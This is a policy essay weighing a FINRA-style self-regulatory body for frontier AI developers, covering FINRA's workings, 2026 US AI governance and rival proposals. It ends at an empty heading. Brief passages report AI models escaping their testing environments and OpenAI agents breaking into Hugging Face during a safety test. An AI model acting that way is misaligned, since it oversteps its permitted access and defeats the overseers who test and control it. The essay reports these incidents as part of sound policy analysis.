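# Industry self-regulation of frontier AI: the case for and against a standards body modelled on FINRA

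## What a self-regulatory organisation is and how FINRA works

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body, run and funded largely by an industry, that writes rules for its members and enforces them. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates the country's stockbrokers. In 2026 Google, its AI chief Demis Hassabis and parts of the Trump administration proposed a similar body for the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence. FINRA works under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves its rules and can overturn its penalties, and brokers cannot simply leave FINRA and go on trading.

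Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them. Such a model might cause large-scale harm by carrying out or assisting a cyberattack, helping someone make a biological weapon, or acting in ways its operators cannot stop (known as loss of control). The cyber risk became concrete for policymakers in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to recent loss-of-control incidents in which models that developers were using internally escaped their testing environments.

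### From promises to public agencies

Ways of governing an industry differ in how much of the work private firms do and in who can overrule them. Company promises are at one end of the range. For example, twenty AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and each decides for itself how to honour them.

An industry-only body is an organisation that companies set up together to write standards. It has no government supervisor and no legal power over firms that stay out. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been planning one.

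The law requires firms to belong to a supervised SRO, and a government agency can approve, change or overturn what the organisation does. Mark Thomas proposed such a body for AI in April 2026. His later article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), adds that the industry pays for a supervised SRO and that the supervisor can order it to act as well as block what it does. Congress has used this form for stockbrokers, futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing. At the far end of the scale, a public agency does the work itself, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft.

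The boundary between a supervised SRO and a public agency is blurred, because supervision comes in degrees. FINRA's history is largely one of increasingly strong supervision by the SEC.

### Where FINRA came from

American brokers regulated themselves long before federal regulation began in 1933. The New York Stock Exchange traces its roots to a 1792 agreement among brokers, as a federal appeals court recounts in a FINRA case (*Eric Smith v. SEC*, Sixth Circuit, 2026). The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the exchanges with a good deal of authority over their members, and the Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade directly with one another rather than on an exchange. Brokers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) under the Maloney Act in 1939.

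William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", loaded but, he hoped, never fired. In 1975 Congress expanded the SEC's authority because, according to the Cato Institute, the private bodies were not doing all that the markets needed. The agency could now approve or review more of their rules and disciplinary actions, and it gained more power to change their rules, write its own and enforce federal law directly. Cato opposes a single FINRA-style body for AI and uses this history as a warning, but the events themselves are largely undisputed. In 2007 the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's internal regulator to form FINRA.

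A proposal for AI could borrow from FINRA as it is today or from the association of 1939, which had far more freedom to run its own affairs.

### Who belongs, who pays and who governs

Anyone who wants to sell securities lawfully must either join a registered securities association or work with a firm that belongs to one. FINRA is the only such association to join, so expulsion from it can amount to expulsion from the business. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered individuals, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It had about 3,700 employees at the end of 2025, down from about 4,200 a year earlier, after a buyout programme and a reorganisation.

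Congress appropriates no money for FINRA. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating revenue of $1,623 million for the year. About two thirds of it comes from fees based on members' revenue, trading volume and number of registered staff. Most of the rest comes from charges for services such as registration and qualification exams, and a smaller amount comes from exchanges and other regulators that hire FINRA. FINRA expects to spend $1,224 million on operations in 2026, roughly a tenth less than it budgeted for 2025. Its annual report gives a larger expense figure, $1,716 million for 2025, mainly because it includes subsidiaries. One of them runs the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of orders and trades in US stocks and options. FINRA must file any new or changed fee with the SEC, which publishes it for comment.

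FINRA's annual report lists $77.6 million in fines for 2025, under 5 percent of net revenue. Its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $74.2 million because it excludes $3.4 million in disgorgement, meaning illicit profits that FINRA made wrongdoers give up. FINRA budgets as if it will collect no fines, keeps the money in a separate account and does not consider it when setting staff pay. These rules address the concern that FINRA would seek out penalties to fund itself, but not the concern that it would go easy on members because their fees fund it.

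The board is supposed to guard against that second danger. By Thomas's count, it has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A public governor may have no material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent tie to one. The government does not pick any of them, but the SEC examines FINRA's budget, governance and pay, and Congress's audit arm reviews how well the SEC does that. Industry people also serve well below board level, on advisory committees and working groups, and some judge disciplinary cases.

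FINRA has thousands of members, most of them too small for their departure to matter much to the others. A similar body for frontier AI developers would start with perhaps five members, each large enough that losing its fees or cooperation would weaken the body.

### How FINRA makes a rule

FINRA rewrote its restrictions on day trading in 2026, and most of the process is on the public record. The old rule applied to margin accounts, in which customers borrow from their broker to trade. A customer who bought and sold the same security within a day, and did so four or more times in five business days, generally became a "pattern day trader" and had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. One reason for the rule was that commissions ate up the returns of people who traded too often. Many brokers no longer charge commissions, so FINRA argued that this reason largely no longer applied.

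Proposals can come from FINRA's staff, a member firm, an investor or the SEC. According to FINRA's website, staff ordinarily develop the idea and work with in-house economists on its likely costs and benefits. They usually take it to advisory committees, and a committee of small firms and another of large firms review it before it goes to the board. The board can then seek public comment, typically for one or two months, or authorise staff to file the proposal with the SEC straight away. In the day-trading case, FINRA drew on a review of its existing rules and on talks with customers and firms.

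The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026) gives the dates from that point. FINRA filed the proposal on 29 December 2025. The SEC published it on 14 January 2026, took comments for 21 days and extended its deadline for acting to 14 April. FINRA answered the comments on 18 March, and on 2 April it amended the timing of the rule's introduction. The SEC approved the amended version on 14 April.

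The new rule drops the "pattern day trader" label and the $25,000 minimum. Brokers must instead check whether a customer's account holds enough equity to cover the risks the customer takes during the day. They can do this by blocking excessive trades as they happen or by calculating any shortfall afterwards. A customer who habitually leaves shortfalls unpaid is barred from further borrowing for up to 90 days. The change took effect on 4 June, and brokers have until 20 October 2027 to phase it in (law firm Orrick, *FINRA replaces day trading margin requirements with new intraday margin standards*, 2026).

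The SEC approved the rule 106 days after FINRA filed it, well within the 240 days from publication that the SEC generally has to decide. That count excludes the earlier work of drafting the rule and taking it through FINRA's committees and board. This was also a fairly easy case, because the rule removed a restriction and retail brokers welcomed it, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Approves Plan Removing Day-Trading Limit for Investors* (2026) reported. A rule that imposed new costs on the same firms might have taken longer, though one example isn't enough to tell.

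FINRA can file a limited class of rule changes for immediate effect, and the SEC then has 60 days to consider whether to suspend them. The statute also allows the SEC to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" an SRO's rules without waiting for a proposal, though Thomas notes that it rarely edits them.

### How FINRA punishes someone

Eric Smith founded a financial services company in Michigan and was its majority owner. One of its subsidiaries was a brokerage and a FINRA member. Smith never registered with FINRA, saying that he took no active part in managing the brokerage's securities business. In 2015, when the parent company was short of money, Smith raised $130,000 by selling notes to four investors. The offering documents described a $1 million consulting fee, half of it already earned, for helping to set up a bank, but no such agreement existed. The documents also didn't mention the hundreds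 of thousands of dollars in principal that the company owed, or would soon owe, to earlier investors.

A routine FINRA examination that year, together with customer complaints, led to an investigation. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Eric S. Smith* (2024), FINRA's enforcement department filed a complaint against Smith and the brokerage on 4 August 2017, charging fraud and failure to register. The hearing lasted eight days.

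FINRA's hearing panels have three members. The chair is a hearing officer whom FINRA employs, and the other two come from the industry and are mostly current or former members of FINRA committees, as FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions* explains. In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. CSSC Brokerage Services, Inc* (2019), dated 2 January 2019, Smith's panel ruled against him, barred him from working with any FINRA member, and ordered him and the brokerage to repay the $130,000. The brokerage, which had already given up its FINRA registration in 2018, also received fines totalling $120,000 and did not appeal.

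Smith appealed, first to the National Adjudicatory Council, an internal FINRA body of industry and non-industry members. FINRA does not enforce a panel's sanction while such an appeal is pending. The council upheld the bar and the repayment order on 18 September 2020, according to the application Smith made to the SEC the following month (Smith, 2020, *Application of Eric S. Smith for Review of Disciplinary Action*). The SEC examined the record afresh and upheld the findings and sanctions on 19 August 2024.

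Only the federal courts remained, and on 27 March 2026 the Sixth Circuit rejected Smith's argument that FINRA had no authority over someone who had never registered. The judges reasoned that Congress gave FINRA power over people "associated with" its members, and that the statutory definition covers anyone who controls a member firm. The court issued an amended opinion on 16 June, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). Elder's *Sixth Circuit Upholds FINRA Jurisdiction Over Unregistered Broker-Dealer Controllers* reports that the court left the bar and the repayment order in place, and that it acknowledged the process may have violated Smith's right to a jury trial but said it could not decide that question for procedural reasons.

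The case took about eleven years from the examination, longer than is typical, because Smith fought at every stage. FINRA's two internal stages took a little over three years from the complaint. The SEC then gave Smith an independent government review, but this was the slowest part of the process. It took nearly four years, more than three of them after the last brief had arrived.

FINRA also depends on the SEC to enforce the penalties it imposes, because it cannot go to federal court itself when someone refuses to comply. The threat of exclusion is probably enough to make a firm comply if it wants to stay in the securities business, but it is much weaker against someone who has already left.

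In 2025, FINRA conducted 970 risk-based examinations of member firms and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific cause. It barred 187 people, suspended 235 and expelled one firm. It also ordered $17.1 million in restitution and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement. These figures don't measure how much misconduct FINRA missed.

### What governed frontier AI in 2026

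Frontier AI had no equivalent. Congress had passed no law setting safety rules for the most capable models. Oversight consisted of voluntary federal testing, state disclosure laws and, for a few weeks in the summer, emergency use of export controls.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It directed federal agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. The National Security Agency administers the classified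 tests (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026), and the agencies involved had a 60-day deadline (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026).

This was a real change for an administration that had spent its first year removing AI rules, but it was narrow. The tests for coverage concern cyber capability, so a model that was very good at biology but unremarkable at hacking might not qualify.

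The federal government also has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops standards but does not regulate. By June 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers to evaluate models before public release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has some of the technical expertise a supervisor would need, but developers could release a model whatever it found.

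Binding obligations came from the states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's S.B. 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce severe risks. Developers must also report serious incidents, in New York within 72 hours. The state bills that CSIS compared set high thresholds for catastrophe, roughly 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

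Neither California nor New York requires an outside body to test a model. Legislators in both states removed a third-party evaluation requirement from their drafts, so developers must only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois's S.B. 315 does make third-party evaluation compulsory. Meanwhile, a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override the ones it considers cumbersome.

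On 12 June, ten days after the order that had promised a voluntary system, the government used export controls to block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen. Thomas writes that the Commerce Department's controls forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions by the end of July. The episode looks strange beside the Smith case because the government took a commercial product off the market almost at once, using a power meant for controlling exports, and then gave way in private talks, without the published standards, hearings or written decisions that a broker can expect from FINRA.

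Four broad positions have emerged on what should replace this. The first favours an industry-run body under government supervision, and the second an industry body with no government supervisor. The third favours a public regulator with its own powers. Anthropic's June proposal, which the Institute for Security and Technology likens to aviation regulation, takes this position and would let the government block a release. The fourth opposes putting any single gatekeeper in charge.

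## The case for a body run by industry and supervised by government

Supporters of a supervised SRO argue that competition makes AI companies less careful than they would be if their rivals had to follow the same rules. An SRO could bind all the leading developers at once, and people who understand the technology would write its rules.

The idea attracted unusually broad support in the summer of 2026. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a standards body modelled on FINRA. According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes tech regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. A Washington Legal Foundation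 commentary (WLF, 2026) also lists Senator Dave McCormick as a backer, though the foundation considers FINRA unconstitutional. The endorsements did not commit anyone to a particular rule, and the proposals differ considerably in their details.

### One rulebook for all rivals

The argument about competition comes mainly from Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. A company that tests its model for longer releases it later and loses customers to faster rivals. It may then find it harder to raise money for the computing power its next model needs. Thomas's chief example is Anthropic, which gave up a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release under the same pressure.

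Suppose two companies are each willing to spend an extra month on testing if the other does too. Neither wants to go first, because a company that waits alone loses a month of sales. Antitrust law restricts coordination between competitors, so they can't easily agree to wait together either. A compulsory rule would make both wait, so neither would fall behind the other. Congress can also protect the rule-making from antitrust claims. Thomas points out that FINRA already sets common standards of conduct for brokers that compete fiercely.

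This is a good argument, but it only works for precautions that the rulebook requires. A developer that wanted to test for two months when the rule demanded one would still bear the cost of the second month alone. A common rulebook could stop companies from undercutting a minimum standard, but they would help set that minimum. The rulebook also has to cover every serious competitor. If membership is voluntary, the least careful company can stay out and the original problem remains.

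Some of the competitors are Chinese. In July the startup Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Thomas would make foreign developers follow the SRO's rules without giving them votes or board seats. The law would bar American cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model until the SRO had certified its US version. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a different approach because their developers have little reason to cooperate. The supervisor would keep a register of open-weight models that had passed its tests, and any company deploying one would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards.

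Thomas accepts that determined individuals would get round these rules, but expects the rules to reach most business use, which accounts for most of the volume. Kahn identifies another gap, since a foreign government could build a dangerous model for its own military and never sell it in the United States. In other countries, American developers could still face rivals that had not taken the tests.

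Rivalry might also help with enforcement. Each rule costs some companies more than others, so Thomas expects at least one member to want any given rule enforced. With so few members, though, they might also be lenient with one another in the hope of the same treatment.

### Expertise, pay and political independence

An outside regulator would have trouble knowing what to look for. Much of the relevant information, such as what data a model learned from and how its developer trained it, is either a trade secret or known only to the people who did the work. An SRO could borrow engineers from its members to help draft rules. It could also hire its own staff at market rates, which Thomas estimates at roughly $1 million a year for a very good AI engineer. Testing also takes a lot of computing power, and Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, expects industry to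 pay for most of it.

Advocates also want rules that can change quickly. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, makes this point in the interview *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Models advance every few months, while a requirement Congress writes into law may remain for years. Thomas would let the SRO make minor changes, such as updating a test, with immediate effect, though the supervisor could suspend them afterwards. Larger changes would go through public comment and need approval within months.

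Congress could give a public agency the same advantages by lifting the limits on pay, funding the agency through charges on industry and exempting it from the usual rule-making timetable. Thomas concedes this, but argues that Congress doesn't do such things for agencies and has repeatedly done them for SROs. His case therefore depends largely on a prediction about Congress, and anyone who expects lawmakers to make an exception for AI has much less reason to prefer an SRO.

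The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* gives another reason to doubt agencies. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier to challenge agency rules, and judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The article predicts that industry self-regulation will become one of the main ways of governing AI in the United States. A supervised SRO wouldn't escape these constraints entirely, because an agency still has to approve its rules.

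A newer argument for an SRO is that it would be more independent of the president. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president has been able to remove the heads of independent agencies at will. That power does not extend to the board of an SRO, which is a private nonprofit organisation. Thomas would allow only the board to remove its own members, and would give them staggered terms of more than four years so that no single presidential term could outlast them all. This protection is only partial, because the supervisor would still answer to the president and could block board candidates, reject the budget and overrule the board's rules. WLF objects to the board's independence, arguing that people who enforce federal law should answer to the president.

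Companies would also gain some predictability. Hassabis told Axios that the government's sudden action against Anthropic's models in June was "a bit of a wake-up call" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). Anthropic had to negotiate for two and a half weeks with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

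### Four versions of the proposal

Thomas has published two designs. In April 2026 he wanted Congress to create a new supervising agency and to recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, as the SRO. Each member company would have a seat on the SRO's board, and the companies' fees would fund it. By July he had changed both the board and funding arrangements and preferred to build the supervisor out of CAISI.

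Google published its version in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. At first the FARO would focus on whether developers follow their own safety procedures. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and an independent auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and done appropriate testing. Audit reports would be confidential, and developers could respond to problems before the auditor finalised the report. Audits against common technical standards would begin once those standards existed.

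A procedural audit can catch a company that breaks its promises but can't reveal much about one whose promises were weak to begin with. Hassabis's essay, a personal statement published the following month, is more ambitious because the body it proposes would test the models themselves.

The fourth version comes from inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it by mid-July, according to Claims Journal. President Trump had not yet reviewed it. The plan would give Wall Street firms as well as AI companies a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, so the plan would give some potential victims a say, though only wealthy and well-organised ones.

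| | Thomas, July version | Google's FARO | Hassabis | Bessent plan, as Claims Journal described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | New agency within the Commerce Department, built from part of CAISI | Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments suggested | Federal oversight, agency not named | SEC |
| Board | Independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three | Independent directors and industry representatives, balance not specified | Independent majority, with technical experts and seats for industry, government and open-source developers | Not specified |
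| Funding | Levy on computing providers | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Membership threshold | A model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, until the supervisor adopts a capability test | The same figure at first, then a capability test | Scores on benchmarks that the body chooses | Not specified |
| Start | Compulsory by statute, with a voluntary forerunner possible sooner | Procedural audits first, compulsory technical audits possible later | Voluntary, then compulsory | Not settled, but closer to voluntary review than to export controls |
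| Sanctions | Extra testing or monitoring from the SRO, suspension or large fines from the supervisor | None specified | None at first, later no US release without a pass | Not specified |

The figure of 10²⁶ refers to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is easy to apply but only loosely related to danger, and Walker notes that smaller models are becoming more capable. Thomas and Google therefore both treat it as temporary, but they disagree about who should decide what replaces it. Google would let either the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology write the capability test, and Hassabis would leave the benchmarks to the standards body. Thomas gives the decision to the supervisor, because existing members could otherwise draw the boundary to suit themselves.

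Three of the four versions contain little about sanctions. Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals, and it's hard to judge whether a body would change anyone's behaviour without knowing how it could penalise a company that ignored it.

### One model's path through Hassabis's scheme

Suppose an American company has just trained a model and hopes to release it in a month. The standards body has chosen a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and fixed a threshold on each. The company can release the model without involving the body if it scores below the thresholds. If it scores above them, the model counts as "Frontier-class" and the company as a "Frontier Lab".

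The standards body would encourage a company with that label to publish technical details of the model, protect its systems against intruders, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. Hassabis believes companies would want the label for its prestige.

The company would then share the model with the standards body up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that handed over its model three days before launch would still meet the essay's terms. Testers would examine what the model could do in cybersecurity, biology and other dangerous areas, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security. They could also check whether the model tries to get past its safety restrictions or deceive people, and whether humans can read its reasoning.

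Suppose the testers find that the model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon. During the voluntary phase, nothing in Hassabis's scheme would stop the company from releasing it anyway. The company might hold back to protect its reputation or because the government intervened by other means. If it released the model, it would be expected to work with the body on any critical weakness discovered after release.

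In the second phase, the company would have to pass the tests before it could offer the model in the United States, even if the model was foreign or open-weight. This phase would begin once the testing had proved "effective and robust", but Hassabis doesn't explain who would decide that or what evidence they would need. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understands the practical argument for starting voluntarily but wants a clear and precise route to compulsory rules, and independent audits. Without a deadline, companies that disliked the tests could always argue that they weren't ready.

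The tests would change as well, perhaps every quarter at first. Developers would help write the early ones, and a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Hassabis wants the body to develop enough expertise to write its own secret tests. In serious circumstances, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies, which goes well beyond anything in Google's white paper.

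Thomas's April article fills in the part that Hassabis leaves out. In the article's example, a developer whose model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk must submit results from further safety tests. If those results are poor, the developer must add safeguards or not release the model. If the developer releases the model without finishing the process, the SRO can suspend it and impose fines that carry the force of federal law. If the SRO fails to act, the supervisor could go to court itself.

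### Thomas's safeguards

Thomas expects critics to say that companies would take over such a body, or that it would overburden them with rules. He answers by proposing a design in which companies, independent governors and the supervisor can each check the others.

He first proposes a board on which independent governors, as FINRA defines them, would have a majority of two or three. Member companies would jointly elect the industry governors instead of each appointing its own, making it harder for a single company to push through a rule that mainly hurt its rivals. Founding companies might temporarily need guaranteed seats as a political concession.

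Independent governors would be chosen in a more unusual way. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose a candidate, who would then need majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the independent governors already on the board. The supervisor could veto the choice but would not have to confirm it. Thomas wants governors whom the whole industry respects, and thinks people with good judgement and experience of confronting management would serve better than the Turing Award winners Hassabis has in mind. But the procedure would also let industry governors block anyone they expect to be troublesome, which might make the independent majority less independent in practice.

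The first board can't be chosen this way because there would be no sitting governors to vote. Congress would have to name the first independent members in the statute or set up a selection committee drawn from industry, government and civil society.

An SRO run by its members might also write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and stop there. To prevent this, Thomas would give the AI supervisor two powers that existing regulators have. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity industry's SRO to propose a standard on a particular subject, but can't impose consequences if the response is poor. The SEC can change an SRO's rules itself. The AI supervisor might, for example, ask for a rule on models that companies use only internally, with a deadline of a few months. If the SRO missed the deadline or sent back something inadequate, the supervisor could write the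 rule. Companies would presumably prefer their own draft to the government's, which would give them a reason to produce a serious one.

This power would be dangerous if the supervisor had a political agenda, which is a real possibility because the president would control the supervisor. Thomas would limit the power to subjects listed in the statute and require public comment and a reasoned explanation. Developers could challenge the result in court.

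Companies could also influence the body through its funding. Thomas's July design replaces company fees with a levy on the businesses that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Users of foreign and open-weight models on American servers would contribute too, and no single developer could threaten to withhold a large part of the budget. The statute would set upper and lower limits on the levy. The design would offer less protection against influence from Google and Microsoft, which both build AI models and sell computing power, so they would still be paying the body that regulated them.

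Enforcement staff would be separate from the people who design the tests. They would audit the whole process, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, including models that a company uses only internally. A developer that disputed a finding would first go through a process aimed at fixing the problem. Formal rulings would be rare, and the developer could appeal them to the SRO's board, then to the government supervisor and finally to a federal court. Each company would also appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the SRO and could report directly to the company's board. Officers whose professional standing came partly from outside the company might find it easier to refuse to approve a model.

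Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy proposes similar safeguards from a conservative starting point in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). He would give members no say over the threshold and let the supervisor rewrite binding rules and review serious sanctions before they took effect. Any compulsory scheme would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. Hoefer is less worried than Bengio about a voluntary start, noting that Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983. That was 44 years after brokers founded FINRA's predecessor, which isn't very reassuring if AI needs binding rules soon.

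Thomas agrees that full powers need legislation, but thinks the president could set up a voluntary forerunner now. The Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national defence, could allow developers to cooperate without antitrust liability. The government could then refuse to buy AI from companies that didn't follow the forerunner's standards.

### What the proposals leave undefined

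*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by three specialists, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), contains the most detailed criticism from people who think a body on FINRA's model could be reasonable. Vinh Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The three object that nobody has settled how the body would be financed, whether companies would have to give it access to their models, or how it would handle findings that ought to be secret.

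A standards body can evaluate only what companies let it see. Companies now decide this one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues would put funding and access, including access to unreleased models, into the same multi-year agreement so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

A standards body for frontier AI would face a secrecy problem that FINRA has never had. An examination of a brokerage doesn't produce information that a foreign military would want. Tests of a frontier model might show how to attack a power grid, and a body with early access to every leading company's models would be an obvious target for spies. If security agencies take charge of the body for that reason, the public may learn very little, but if they stay away, dangerous abilities may go unexamined. One proposal is to decide in advance which results the body publishes,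 which it shares only with the developer and which it classifies.

Measurement may be the hardest of these problems. In *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Tabassi explains that drug regulators could rely on randomised trials, a more or less settled method, while AI evaluators have to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time", even as what they are measuring keeps changing. Once a model has to pass a benchmark before release, developers have a reason to train for the benchmark. They can also run a published test privately and submit the model only when they know it will pass. The public is likely to assume that a model that passed is safe.

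Hassabis's secret tests would help with the first two problems, but not with the third or with dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. Walker also acknowledges that there is no consensus on what a good standard looks like, and gives this as a reason to create the FARO. Nguyen and colleagues conclude instead that the body should certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and should describe its early results as provisional. On this point, their proposal is closer to Google's audits than to Hassabis's pass-or-fail tests.

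They disagree with all four proposals about industry's role. They compare a body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the issuers whose products they rated. A majority of public governors doesn't satisfy them, since those governors can have conflicts of interest too. They would instead use money from outside the industry to pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested", let companies fund the shared testing tools, and have research institutions and civil-society groups carry out the evaluations.

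This would leave the industry with much less of a role in regulating itself. Thomas wants company engineers on the drafting committees because they know things that outsiders don't, while Nguyen and colleagues would keep all company money out of drafting and use company talent to build the tools. Their arrangement looks safer from company influence, but they don't say who would provide the neutral funding, and inside knowledge may be most useful in writing the standards.

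They also doubt that the EU, the UK, South Korea or Japan would accept a body funded by American companies as a judge of international standards. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect funding for work on privacy and other rights. None of the four plans includes seats for allied governments.

### The draft order stalls

Hassabis hoped to have the new body running before the end of 2026, and for a few weeks the administration seemed to be moving in that direction. Kat Duffy, the third Council on Foreign Relations author, told Klonick and colleagues that this model suited the White House because Anthropic's alternative would have expanded the federal bureaucracy and OpenAI's depended on international cooperation. Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for companies that produce the most advanced models. The order had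 stalled by 27 August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The next day, Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, over the objections of Nvidia and other technology companies.

Trump had already postponed a different order, on AI and cybersecurity, on 21 May, saying that he disliked parts of it and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Musk, Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to him in the preceding day or so. On 2 June he signed the voluntary testing order. It gave the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI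 Governance Initiatives* (2026).

An even lighter measure followed the stalled SRO order, a set of voluntary safety standards that Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed on 29 September, as CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported. The accord provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been planning an industry-only body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

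## The case for an industry body without government oversight, and how voluntary AI promises have held up

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted a standards body with federal oversight. They turned to an industry-only body after the White House's draft order stalled, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The case for SAFA is therefore mostly that the companies can start now and the government can give the body legal force later.

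### Starting without Washington

In September 2026, Congress was making little progress as the midterm elections approached, and the White House was not pushing for new AI rules. Its officials had told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. This account comes from Li Jia's (李佳) *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays reporting by The Information. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* had already doubted that the leading federal bill would pass.

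The argument also assumes that serious harm could come soon. During a recent safety test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-source models and code. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for AI development to slow down, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the idea. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". If these people are right, a regulator that takes several years to set up may open too late. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees and calls such predictions irresponsible, and President Trump has dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes".

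A private body can begin some of the necessary work without a statute, including writing tests, defining what counts as an incident and deciding who is competent to audit a developer. If Congress later wanted compulsory rules, it could adopt ones that people had already tried. Illinois requires third-party evaluation of models, so a shared standard for evaluators could be useful there whatever Congress did.

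The stockbrokers' association, which was voluntary to join for decades, is a precedent for voluntary membership but a poor one for operating without government oversight. Stockbrokers set it up under a federal statute, and it answered to the SEC from the start. It is also hard to say how SAFA would affect the chances of legislation. Congress might welcome a set of working rules that it could adopt, or it might decide that the industry was already handling the problem.

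### What the three companies are planning

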